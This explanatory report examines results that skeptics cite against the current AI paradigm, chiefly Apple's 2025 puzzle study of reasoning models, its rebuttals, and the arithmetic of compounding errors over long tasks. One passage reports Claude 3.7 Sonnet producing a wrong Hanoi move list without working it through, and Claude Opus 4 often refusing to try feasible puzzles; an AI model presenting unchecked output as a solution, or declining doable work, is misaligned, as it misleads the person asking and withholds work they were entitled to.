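# Results from 2024 to 2026 cited as confirming skepticism about the current AI paradigm

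## What the skeptics claim and how a test result bears on it

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most of their rivals come from the current paradigm in artificial intelligence. Developers train a large neural network on text and other data, then train it further to reason and act, often by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well). Skeptics doubt that this approach leads to general intelligence, and some doubt that it leads even to dependable products. Between 2024 and 2026 they cited disappointing results as confirmation: reasoning models that failed on larger puzzles, mathematics scores that fell when researchers altered the problems, grid puzzles and games that people solved and models did not, a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers, AI agents that ran businesses at a loss, surveys in which companies reported little return, and launches that fell short of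 expectations.

### The systems under test

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The output limit is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write out a long chain of working before it answers. That working also uses tokens, so the output limit can determine the result of a test.

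Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). For years this meant bigger training runs. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) states that this method dominated from 2019 through 2024 and describes a newer kind of scaling in which the model uses more computation while it answers. Skeptics who attack "pure scaling" mostly mean the older method.

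An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps toward a goal. The harness is the software around the model that controls what input it receives, what it can remember and which tools it has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the harness then turns the outcome into new input for the model. Terms vary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness and notes that adding a harness may produce an ability the model lacks on its own. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise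 it with no change to the model.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It inflates scores, so skeptics have good reason to raise it whenever a model does surprisingly well on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

### Four claims

Sorting skeptical claims works better than sorting skeptics, because skeptics agree on some claims and not others. The journalist Casey Newton divided the field into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that this got wrong both who the skeptics are and what they believe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made all four of the claims below. François Chollet, who designed the ARC grid puzzles and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, shares some of Marcus's doubts about reasoning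 and scaling but not his low opinion of agents.

The oldest claim is that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. In his August 2025 essay *GPT-5*, Marcus called the core weakness of these models an "inability to generalize broadly". He traced the diagnosis to his 1998 experiments, in which neural networks could not reliably extend a rule beyond the range of their training examples. This drop in accuracy on inputs unlike the training data is usually called the problem of distribution shift. In 2026, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he still described "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization".

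Chollet gave a more mechanical version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, when he described language models as a "big interpolative memory". To interpolate is to fill in between known points, so in this view a model handles a question it hasn't seen by blending what it has stored about similar ones. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites a related term, Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS conference.

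The skeptics differ in how strongly they hold the claim. Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes analogy and some kind of "world model", an internal picture of how things work. She did not think language models had this capacity yet, leaving open the possibility that they could gain it. Chollet's foundation has narrowed its position further. *ARC-AGI-3* applies the charge of memorization only to base models, meaning language models that do no extended reasoning when answering. It credits reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but holds that they automate a field only if the base model already has good knowledge of it and answers can be checked exactly. Marcus conceded much less in his August 2025 essay, where he wrote that the 1998 weakness remained in the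 latest models.

The evidence for this claim comes from tests on which memory should help little. Some are perturbation studies, which alter known problems and measure how much accuracy changes. Others use puzzles that the experimenter can make larger, or puzzles that are new to everyone. Marcus cites Apple's puzzle experiment as evidence for the claim in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites that experiment and the perturbation studies as signs that high benchmark accuracy does not necessarily mean robust reasoning.

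The claim that scaling brings diminishing returns is about a trend, and it is slipperier than it looks. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it. In simplified form:

L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the error, C is the computing power, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Doubling C multiplies L by the same factor each time, 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, each doubling would reduce the error by about 3.4 percent, so each further 3.4 percent reduction would take twice as much additional computing power as the one before. Nobody disputes that returns diminish in this sense even when the law holds perfectly.

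Marcus makes a stronger claim. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) repeats two objections from a 2022 essay: that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", and that predicting text better is different from comprehending it, so the laws could hold without producing much that anyone needs. He told Communications of the ACM's *Not on the Best Path* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also described scaling laws in late 2024 as empirical observations, not physical laws. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* (2025) cites a survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence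 (AGI). But someone can expect scaling to fall short of AGI and still expect the next model to be much better than the last. The results that skeptics cite here are disappointing launches, above all that of GPT-5, which Marcus called "just the latest incremental advance".

Marcus was blunter about agents, writing in August 2025 that general-purpose agents "suck so badly people struggle to find real-world use cases for them". This claim is about reliability and does not depend on any theory of reasoning, since a model that reasons well nearly all the time can still ruin a long task with one bad step. The natural test is to have an agent do a real job, such as running a shop. Chollet's foundation disagrees with Marcus, describing coding agents in *ARC-AGI-3* as a considerable commercial success and expecting agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

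Marcus has also argued since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), his current version of the argument, he says that training and running the models is expensive, competition pushes prices down, and profits "remain elusive". He reads studies that found no return on investment as support for his warnings about reliability. He also admits in the article that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

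This argument conflates the value customers get with the money sellers make. A price war hurts sellers but leaves more of the value with customers, so an AI company's losses are weak evidence about whether its product works. Surveys of business returns and the trial with programmers are evidence about the value to customers. Share prices, which Marcus also cites, reflect what investors expect sellers to earn.

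### From one failure to a whole paradigm

In each case, a particular model failed a particular test in a particular setup. From this, skeptics draw a conclusion about every system the paradigm can produce. That conclusion follows only if the test was fair, the model had a reasonable chance to show its ability, and later models of the same kind will fail too.

Suppose a researcher tests whether language models can plan by giving a model seating puzzles for a wedding. Each puzzle lists the guests, the number of tables and the pairs who must not share a table. The model easily solves the puzzles with eight guests but none of the 20 with 80 guests, and she reports that the current paradigm cannot plan.

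Her test is unfair if the rules in the 80-guest puzzles contradict one another, because then no seating plan is valid and the model scores zero whatever it writes. It is also unfair if her marking program accepts only one seating plan when several satisfy the rules.

Subtler faults are more common than broken answer keys. Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* points out that a single accuracy figure mixes language understanding, memorization, shortcuts and reasoning. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, asked models to state the rule behind their answers to simple grid puzzles. They concluded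 that accuracy can overestimate a model's grasp of abstract concepts when the puzzles are presented as text and underestimate it when they are presented as images.

Suppose the wedding puzzles are sound, but the instructions require about 30 words of justification for every seat. Eighty guests take 2,400 words, or about 3,200 tokens. With an output limit of 2,000 tokens, the response breaks off around the fiftieth guest, so the score of zero isn't evidence about the model's planning ability. A skeptic could reasonably reply that a good planner would notice the limit and write less, but only if the researcher told the model about the limit.

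Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a test-taker manages on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, where failing one test does not prove that an ability is absent. Mitchell gives an example from the study of infants. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers thought the babies did know, but forgot to search or could not coordinate the movements.

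Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, likewise found that several small models assigned probabilities that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but did poorly when asked to judge the sentences directly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds two more obstacles, limits on computation at the time of answering and comparisons in which human participants got helpful context that the models did not. When an agent does poorly, the harness may also be at fault, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* observes that the autonomy and flexibility that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate.

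A determined defender can blame every failure on the test conditions and never concede that a model lacks an ability. Researchers can check that explanation by raising the output limit or supplying the missing tool, then running the test again. If the model still fails, the explanation was wrong.

Finally, suppose the puzzles are sound and the limit is generous, but the model still fails. The finding is then correct for that model. If a new model built the same way seats all 80 guests a year later, the researcher's conclusion about the paradigm was false, even though she made no mistake in her experiment.

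Skeptics have a reason to expect failures to last. Marcus calls the failure to generalize "principled", meaning that it follows from how these systems learn, so more of the same training will not remove it. If he is right, later models should keep failing tests that require real generalization. The premise about later models is the one that can be checked against new results. The key event is a reversal, the first time a general-purpose model passes a test that skeptics had cited earlier models for failing.

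Reversals need the same scrutiny as failures. If the researcher published her 20 puzzles, the new model may have trained on them, and only a fresh batch can show whether it plans. Even a fresh batch may not be enough, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model generate and solve enormous numbers of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions until hardly anything in the real test is new to it. One can also dispute what counts as a model of the same kind, since Marcus holds, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods to their products.

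When a newer model passes a test that earlier models failed, how much that should change a skeptic's mind depends on what the skeptic claimed. The result refutes the claim that models of this kind cannot do the task, but not the claim that they have some deeper deficit, which Marcus has made for years. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes an exchange about the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in which Marcus granted that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up" but saw no reason to think the underlying lack of "cognitive models of the world" had gone away. This position is coherent, but it makes success on any published example nearly irrelevant. The obvious way to test it is with new problems of the same type. If newer models keep passing those, the deeper deficit explains less and less of their behavior.

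Chollet has been more explicit about what his own test can show. In a passage Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog in January 2025, Chollet wrote that failing it shows "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". Passing it shows some fluid intelligence but reveals little about how much.

The same three questions apply outside the laboratory: was the test fair, did the system have a reasonable chance, and do later systems still fail? A survey of companies may count only the gains that show up in their accounts within a few months. The companies may have bought an AI tool but never made it part of anyone's work, and the vendor may have replaced the tool by the time the survey is published.

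## Apple's puzzle experiment on reasoning models

In June 2025, six Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles and failed completely on larger ones. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some of them had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, an earlier study of altered mathematics problems. The new paper drew wide public attention, and Marcus wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that his own essay about it had well over 150,000 readers, a record for his newsletter.

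The researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics tests. On AIME, an American high-school contest, human entrants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but the models scored lower in 2025. Contamination would explain this, since the 2024 questions had had more time to leak into training data. Puzzles also let an experimenter raise the difficulty in small steps while keeping the rules the same. They don't eliminate contamination, though. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, and the researchers pointed to training data when trying to explain why the models did better on some puzzles than on others.

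### Puzzles, models and grading

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves.

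In Checker Jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones face each other in a row with one empty square between them, and the two colors must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other color to reach it, but can't move backward. Each of the 2n checkers has to travel n + 1 squares, for a total of 2n(n + 1) squares. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which requires n² jumps of two squares each. The remaining 2n squares are covered by single slides, so the puzzle takes n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1.

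In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs and three people when there were more. Blocks World starts with two stacks of lettered blocks, which the player must interleave into one stack by moving only the top blocks.

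| Puzzle | What the researchers increased | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed (varies by model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^n − 1 (31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8) | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each color | (n + 1)² − 1 (24 for 4 of each) | about 4 of each |
| River Crossing | actor and agent pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | blocks | grows roughly in line with the blocks | by 30 blocks |

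Apple's team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. The team chose these models because their reasoning is visible. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but only for accuracy. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and none of the models had tools.

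Each prompt gave the rules and a small worked example and asked for the complete list of moves. A program extracted the list from the answer, and a simulator played it out move by move. A longer route than necessary was fine, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. A model that failed all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 11 percent (the 95 percent upper bound), so it is fair to call its success rate "near zero" but not to say that it never succeeds.

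### What the models did

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored about zero, so the extra training had only raised the difficulty at which the models failed.

The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to reason less, although they had used only part of their token budget. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a built-in limit on how far longer reasoning can help. They also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles Claude often found the right answer early and then wasted effort on wrong ones. On medium puzzles it went through wrong answers before reaching the right one, and past the point of collapse it never found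 a right answer.

In another test, the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Mirzadeh regarded this result as central. In a message quoted in Marcus's *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he says the claim was that the models' process, judging by the steps they show, "is not logical and intelligent", and that nobody is claiming people have no limits.

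The last finding was that Claude made its first mistake much later in the Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing. With ten disks, it typically made about 100 correct moves before going wrong, while in River Crossing it went wrong after about four. It was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes only 11.

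"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports that some models made an error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the ten-disk solution, so a model following the algorithm should not fail sooner with 12 disks. Chance could account for some of the difference, as could models abandoning tasks they predict will be long.

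Marcus called the Hanoi failures "truly embarrassing", because Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957 and a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn it. By his reading of Apple's charts, Claude got less than 80 percent right with seven disks and almost nothing right with eight. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to be more reliable than people. That's a reasonable thing to ask of a product, but reliability is a separate question from whether a model can reason. When someone loses track during the 255 moves that eight disks require, we normally treat it as an error of execution and don't conclude that they can't reason.

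### Did the models run out of room?

In the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, while he supplied the idea and ran the experiments. The paper went viral. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces Lawsen's later statement that he had intended "obvious satire", and The Decoder reports that he described the paper as a joke full of errors. The paper nevertheless contained correct arithmetic after some repairs.

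Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write down, so a full answer takes roughly

T ≈ 10 · (2^n − 1)

tokens. Twelve disks need 40,950, which fits in a budget of 64,000. Thirteen need 81,910, which doesn't. With that budget, the Claude and DeepSeek models could not have passed with 13 disks or more in the format that Apple required. A limit of 100,000 tokens would leave room for 13 disks but not for 14.

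Lawsen's first version put the limit much lower, at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse almost perfectly. Lawsen got this figure by assuming that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised version, Lawsen drops the assumption, corrects a small error in the number of tokens per move, and concedes that most of the models collapsed well before they could have run out of tokens.

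Shojaee and colleagues at Apple answered their critics in a revised version of the paper. They removed every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the models' accuracy collapses at seven or eight. At Lawsen's own rate of tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the budget. A model that runs out of tokens leaves a list of moves that is correct up to where it stops, but the first wrong move in these lists came at around move 40 of 255.

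A model can also stop long before it has to. Lawsen quotes one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, saw something similar when he reran the Hanoi test. Chan (2025) reports in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through it. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, often refused to try. Chan thought this explained why the reasoning got shorter, and he considered it good judgment by the models.

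That is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a wrong list of moves is worse for the person who asked than a refusal. Giving up also can't explain the whole pattern, since Chan saw it start at nine disks, after accuracy had already begun to collapse at seven or eight.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the Hanoi puzzle in small stages. Each prompt showed the current position and asked only for the next few moves, and the next prompt continued from where those moves ended. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from around eight disks, although no single answer was long. It also used fewer tokens per request on the towers it couldn't solve, which is hard to explain by answer length.

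The staged test rules out the output limit as the main cause of failure at eight disks. It doesn't show whether the model failed to plan or accumulated small slips, because a trial succeeded only if all of its moves, at least 255, were legal and led to the goal. The team also had two copies of the model take turns and talk to each other. This setup did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. Most of those runs broke no rules, but the two copies moved disks back and forth without making progress.

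### River crossings with no solution

The River Crossing objection was simpler and more damaging. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Apple tested larger groups with that boat and scored the models as failing. Lawsen objected that a model would get zero for correctly recognizing that the task was impossible. It's unclear how often that happened, because Apple's team filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format. Either way, zeros on unsolvable puzzles don't measure reasoning ability.

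In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They write that the need for a larger boat changes the structure of the problem and makes it less suitable as a test of planning, but they do not explicitly say that the cases they removed had no solution. Their stronger defense is that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 crossings.

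Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with solvable cases only, again with ten trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. The result still shows that Gemini could write out nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple.

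The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Difficulty therefore didn't rise steadily with size, as Apple's design had assumed. (The Spanish paper has a slip of its own here. Its discussion describes cases with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having more solutions, when by its own criterion they have none.)

The three-pair version of River Crossing matters most to the skeptics' case because it is small, solvable and within the models' output limit. Six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, so there are at most 2^7 = 128 positions, and many of those break the rules. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggested that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web, so the models had not memorized them. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under the puzzle's usual names, "missionaries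 and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". He and Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since River Crossing requires searching for the next move, while Tower of Hanoi can be solved by following a known rule.

Chan also found some of the best evidence for the other side. The models seemed to do much better on three pairs when he used one of the puzzle's familiar names instead of "actors and agents". Sometimes a model gave the right final answer without reaching it in its working, which suggests that it had remembered a solution. At least on this puzzle, part of the success came from memory. But in the Spanish team's tests, which used Apple's prompts with only minor changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the boat for two, the size that Apple used for three pairs. So a reasoning model from the same year could handle the kind of small case on which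 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed.

### Does writing a program count?

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. He reported very high accuracy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens each, though he ran too few trials for proper statistics. Chan argued that a sensible person would also write a program, as he would himself, because he would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand. He saw no reason to judge a language model without the code interpreter that products such as ChatGPT already include.

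Apple's authors replied that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of understanding. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method. Marcus had used the same comparison. He also said the programs vindicated his own position, because code is symbolic and he has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

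Apple's researchers are right that a memorized Hanoi program is weak evidence of reasoning, but the exam comparison fits their experiment badly. A student who sets up an integral correctly and makes an arithmetic mistake late in the solution has shown a good deal of understanding, and a teacher would give most of the marks. Apple's simulator gave no partial credit. The researchers also invoked the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands nothing. If that argument works, it also counts against their own test, because carrying out a supplied algorithm without error is exactly what the man in the room does.

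The test with the supplied algorithm has a similar problem. Critics said the Hanoi algorithm didn't help because the models already knew it and had trouble carrying it out by hand. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful gain. However, the Checker Jumping procedure in their prompt is a trial-and-error search that tries each legal move and backs up when stuck, without specifying which move to choose. A model that followed it faithfully would still have to find the solution, so this second test can't isolate the ability to follow steps. The finding does hold for the Hanoi test, which can isolate that ability.

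Tools also made a large difference to much newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that on a different benchmark, Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 were nearly perfect at a depth of 255 with tools and had negligible accuracy without them. This result supports the view that language models are unreliable at long exact procedures on their own, but it also means that the limitation matters much less in a system that can run code. Marcus's claim of victory doesn't help the broader skeptical case either, because if the code counts as a success for symbolic methods, a language model still wrote it, and the current paradigm includes agents that write and run programs.

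### How much of the conclusion stands

The critics mostly did not dispute the results on easy and medium puzzles, and nothing they raised undermines Apple's finding that extra reasoning wastes effort on easy problems and helps on harder ones. The Hanoi collapse at around eight disks also holds for the models of early 2025, and the Spanish team found it in a model that Apple had not tested. The claim about shrinking effort is weaker. The models did write less, but Apple's token counts could not distinguish a limit on reasoning from a decision to stop, and Chan's transcripts offer an ordinary explanation for Claude above eight disks.

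The evidence for "fundamental barriers" is weaker. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning, and they tested only a handful of models from one period. According to Chan, a stronger case would need a theoretical result or a solid empirical trend, an explanation of why the limitation matters for the things that make people optimistic about language models, and a reason to expect it to survive further work. Apple's paper developed none of these. The closest it came to giving such a reason was its finding that models did no better when given the Hanoi algorithm, which is evidence about execution over hundreds of steps.

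Marcus drew a more modest lesson that is easier to defend. He agreed with critics that larger models might do better, but said nobody could know in advance which model was big enough for which problem. Some of the models Apple tested seemed to have mastered the Tower of Hanoi at six disks but were failing by eight, so anyone who had tested them only on shorter towers would have trusted them too much.

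## How small error rates produce a sudden collapse

A model can go from usually solving a six-disk tower to almost never solving a nine-disk one without getting any worse at single moves. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of L moves with probability

P = p^L

The length H that it completes half the time comes from setting p^H equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms:

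H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per move (p) | Success with 8 disks (255 moves) | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | 69 moves |
| 0.999 | 77% | 693 moves |
| 0.9999 | 97% | 6,931 moves |

Making errors ten times rarer lets the model make about ten times as many moves with the same chance of success. Each extra disk about doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At p = 0.99, the model solves 73 percent of five-disk towers, 53 percent with six disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with nine. Plotted against the number of disks, this decline looks like a sudden collapse.

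### How well this fits Apple's results

Shojaee and colleagues reported early first errors, such as one around move 40 of 255. These are evidence against a shortage of tokens as the cause, but they are consistent with compounding errors. If a model gets each move right with constant probability p, the chance that its first mistake falls on move k is p^(k−1) · (1 − p), which is highest for the first move. On a long task, the average position of the first mistake is about 1/(1 − p). A model that errs once in 100 moves therefore makes its first mistake at around move 100 on average, whether the puzzle takes a thousand moves or a million.

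That expression doesn't include the length of the task, so a model should get about as far with 12 disks as with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves in with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. The first error in a single run can fall almost anywhere, so an average of 100 moves over 25 runs has a standard error of about 20. The gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but a few unusual results are to be expected across several models and four puzzles.

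Claude's results on short towers don't fit a constant error rate as well. A first error at around move 100 implies an accuracy per move of p = 0.99, which predicts 73 percent success with five disks, but Claude was nearly perfect there. Compounding explains much of the collapse, but something about the longer tasks must also have made each move less reliable.

Critics also blamed the collapse on random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the likeliest. Over thousands of tokens, a few unlucky picks could ruin an answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the likeliest token. It still collapsed, and did so at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at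 nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero and at 30 with ordinary sampling.

That rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but the formula still applies if the most likely token is sometimes wrong. At temperature zero a model should give the same answer every time, so it either solves a puzzle every time or never does, and a model that succeeds one time in five with sampling will probably fail. DeepSeek-R1's sampled results fit the formula well. Its 18.2 percent success rate over 255 moves implies a p of about 0.993, which predicts about 3 percent success with nine disks. A model with a true success rate of 3 percent has more than a 40 percent chance of failing 25 times in a row.

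The formula explains failures on the shorter puzzles poorly. For success to fall to 4 percent, accuracy per move has to drop to 98.7 percent on the eight-disk tower, 87 percent on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color (24 moves), and 75 percent on River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves). A model that gets a quarter of its moves wrong has trouble with the moves themselves. Shojaee and colleagues cited Checker Jumping and River Crossing in their reply about sampling, and they were right that long answers can't explain the failures on those puzzles.

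### Carrying out a plan the model already has

The computer scientist Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce one token at a time). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) used the same arithmetic to argue, more hopefully, that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. A model with 98.9 percent accuracy per step completes 64 steps about half the time. Raising accuracy to 99.5 percent doubles that length to about 128 steps, and 99.7 percent roughly doubles it again. On a benchmark of short questions, these gains of 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points would look like slowing progress.

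Small gains on short tests can mean large gains on long tasks, which weakens one argument for diminishing returns. But this doesn't show that accuracy per step will keep rising.

Sinha and colleagues also thought that critics had mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. To isolate execution, they gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model got the knowledge it needed from the dictionary and the plan from the named words, so it only had to execute the plan.

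The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, told to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no extra knowledge and mid-sized models could already do a single step.

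Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which breaks the assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes: the growing length of the conversation and the model's exposure to its own mistakes. To separate them, they wrote made-up histories into the conversation and controlled the share of wrong totals. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because models are trained to continue text in the likeliest way, and a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

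Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation, or it may have helped that the setup removed their earlier reasoning. The second explanation has some support because deleting the history also helped models without reasoning, while asking models to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

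Apple's main results came from reasoning models, so self-conditioning is not an obvious explanation for Claude's weaker accuracy on tall towers. But the experiments aren't quite comparable, because the Qwen3 models had mistakes from earlier turns in their context, while Claude wrote its whole solution in one answer.

Sinha and colleagues then asked how many numbers a model could add correctly in a single turn at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could add at most six when they had to answer directly. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the constant-rate formula, those lengths imply one error in about 540 steps for Gemini and one in about 10,000 for GPT-5. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model can add numbers in any order or in groups. Each move in the Tower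 of Hanoi depends on the one before, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it could write out 2,176 correct Hanoi moves.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly from Cognizant AI Lab, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate per move has about a 1 in 10^456 chance of getting every move right unaided.

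Their system asked for one move at a time. Each call to the model contained the current position, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system requested at least three answers for every move and kept requesting more until one answer led all others by three votes. If the only competition is between the right answer and one wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

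P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, and the whole million-move solution succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

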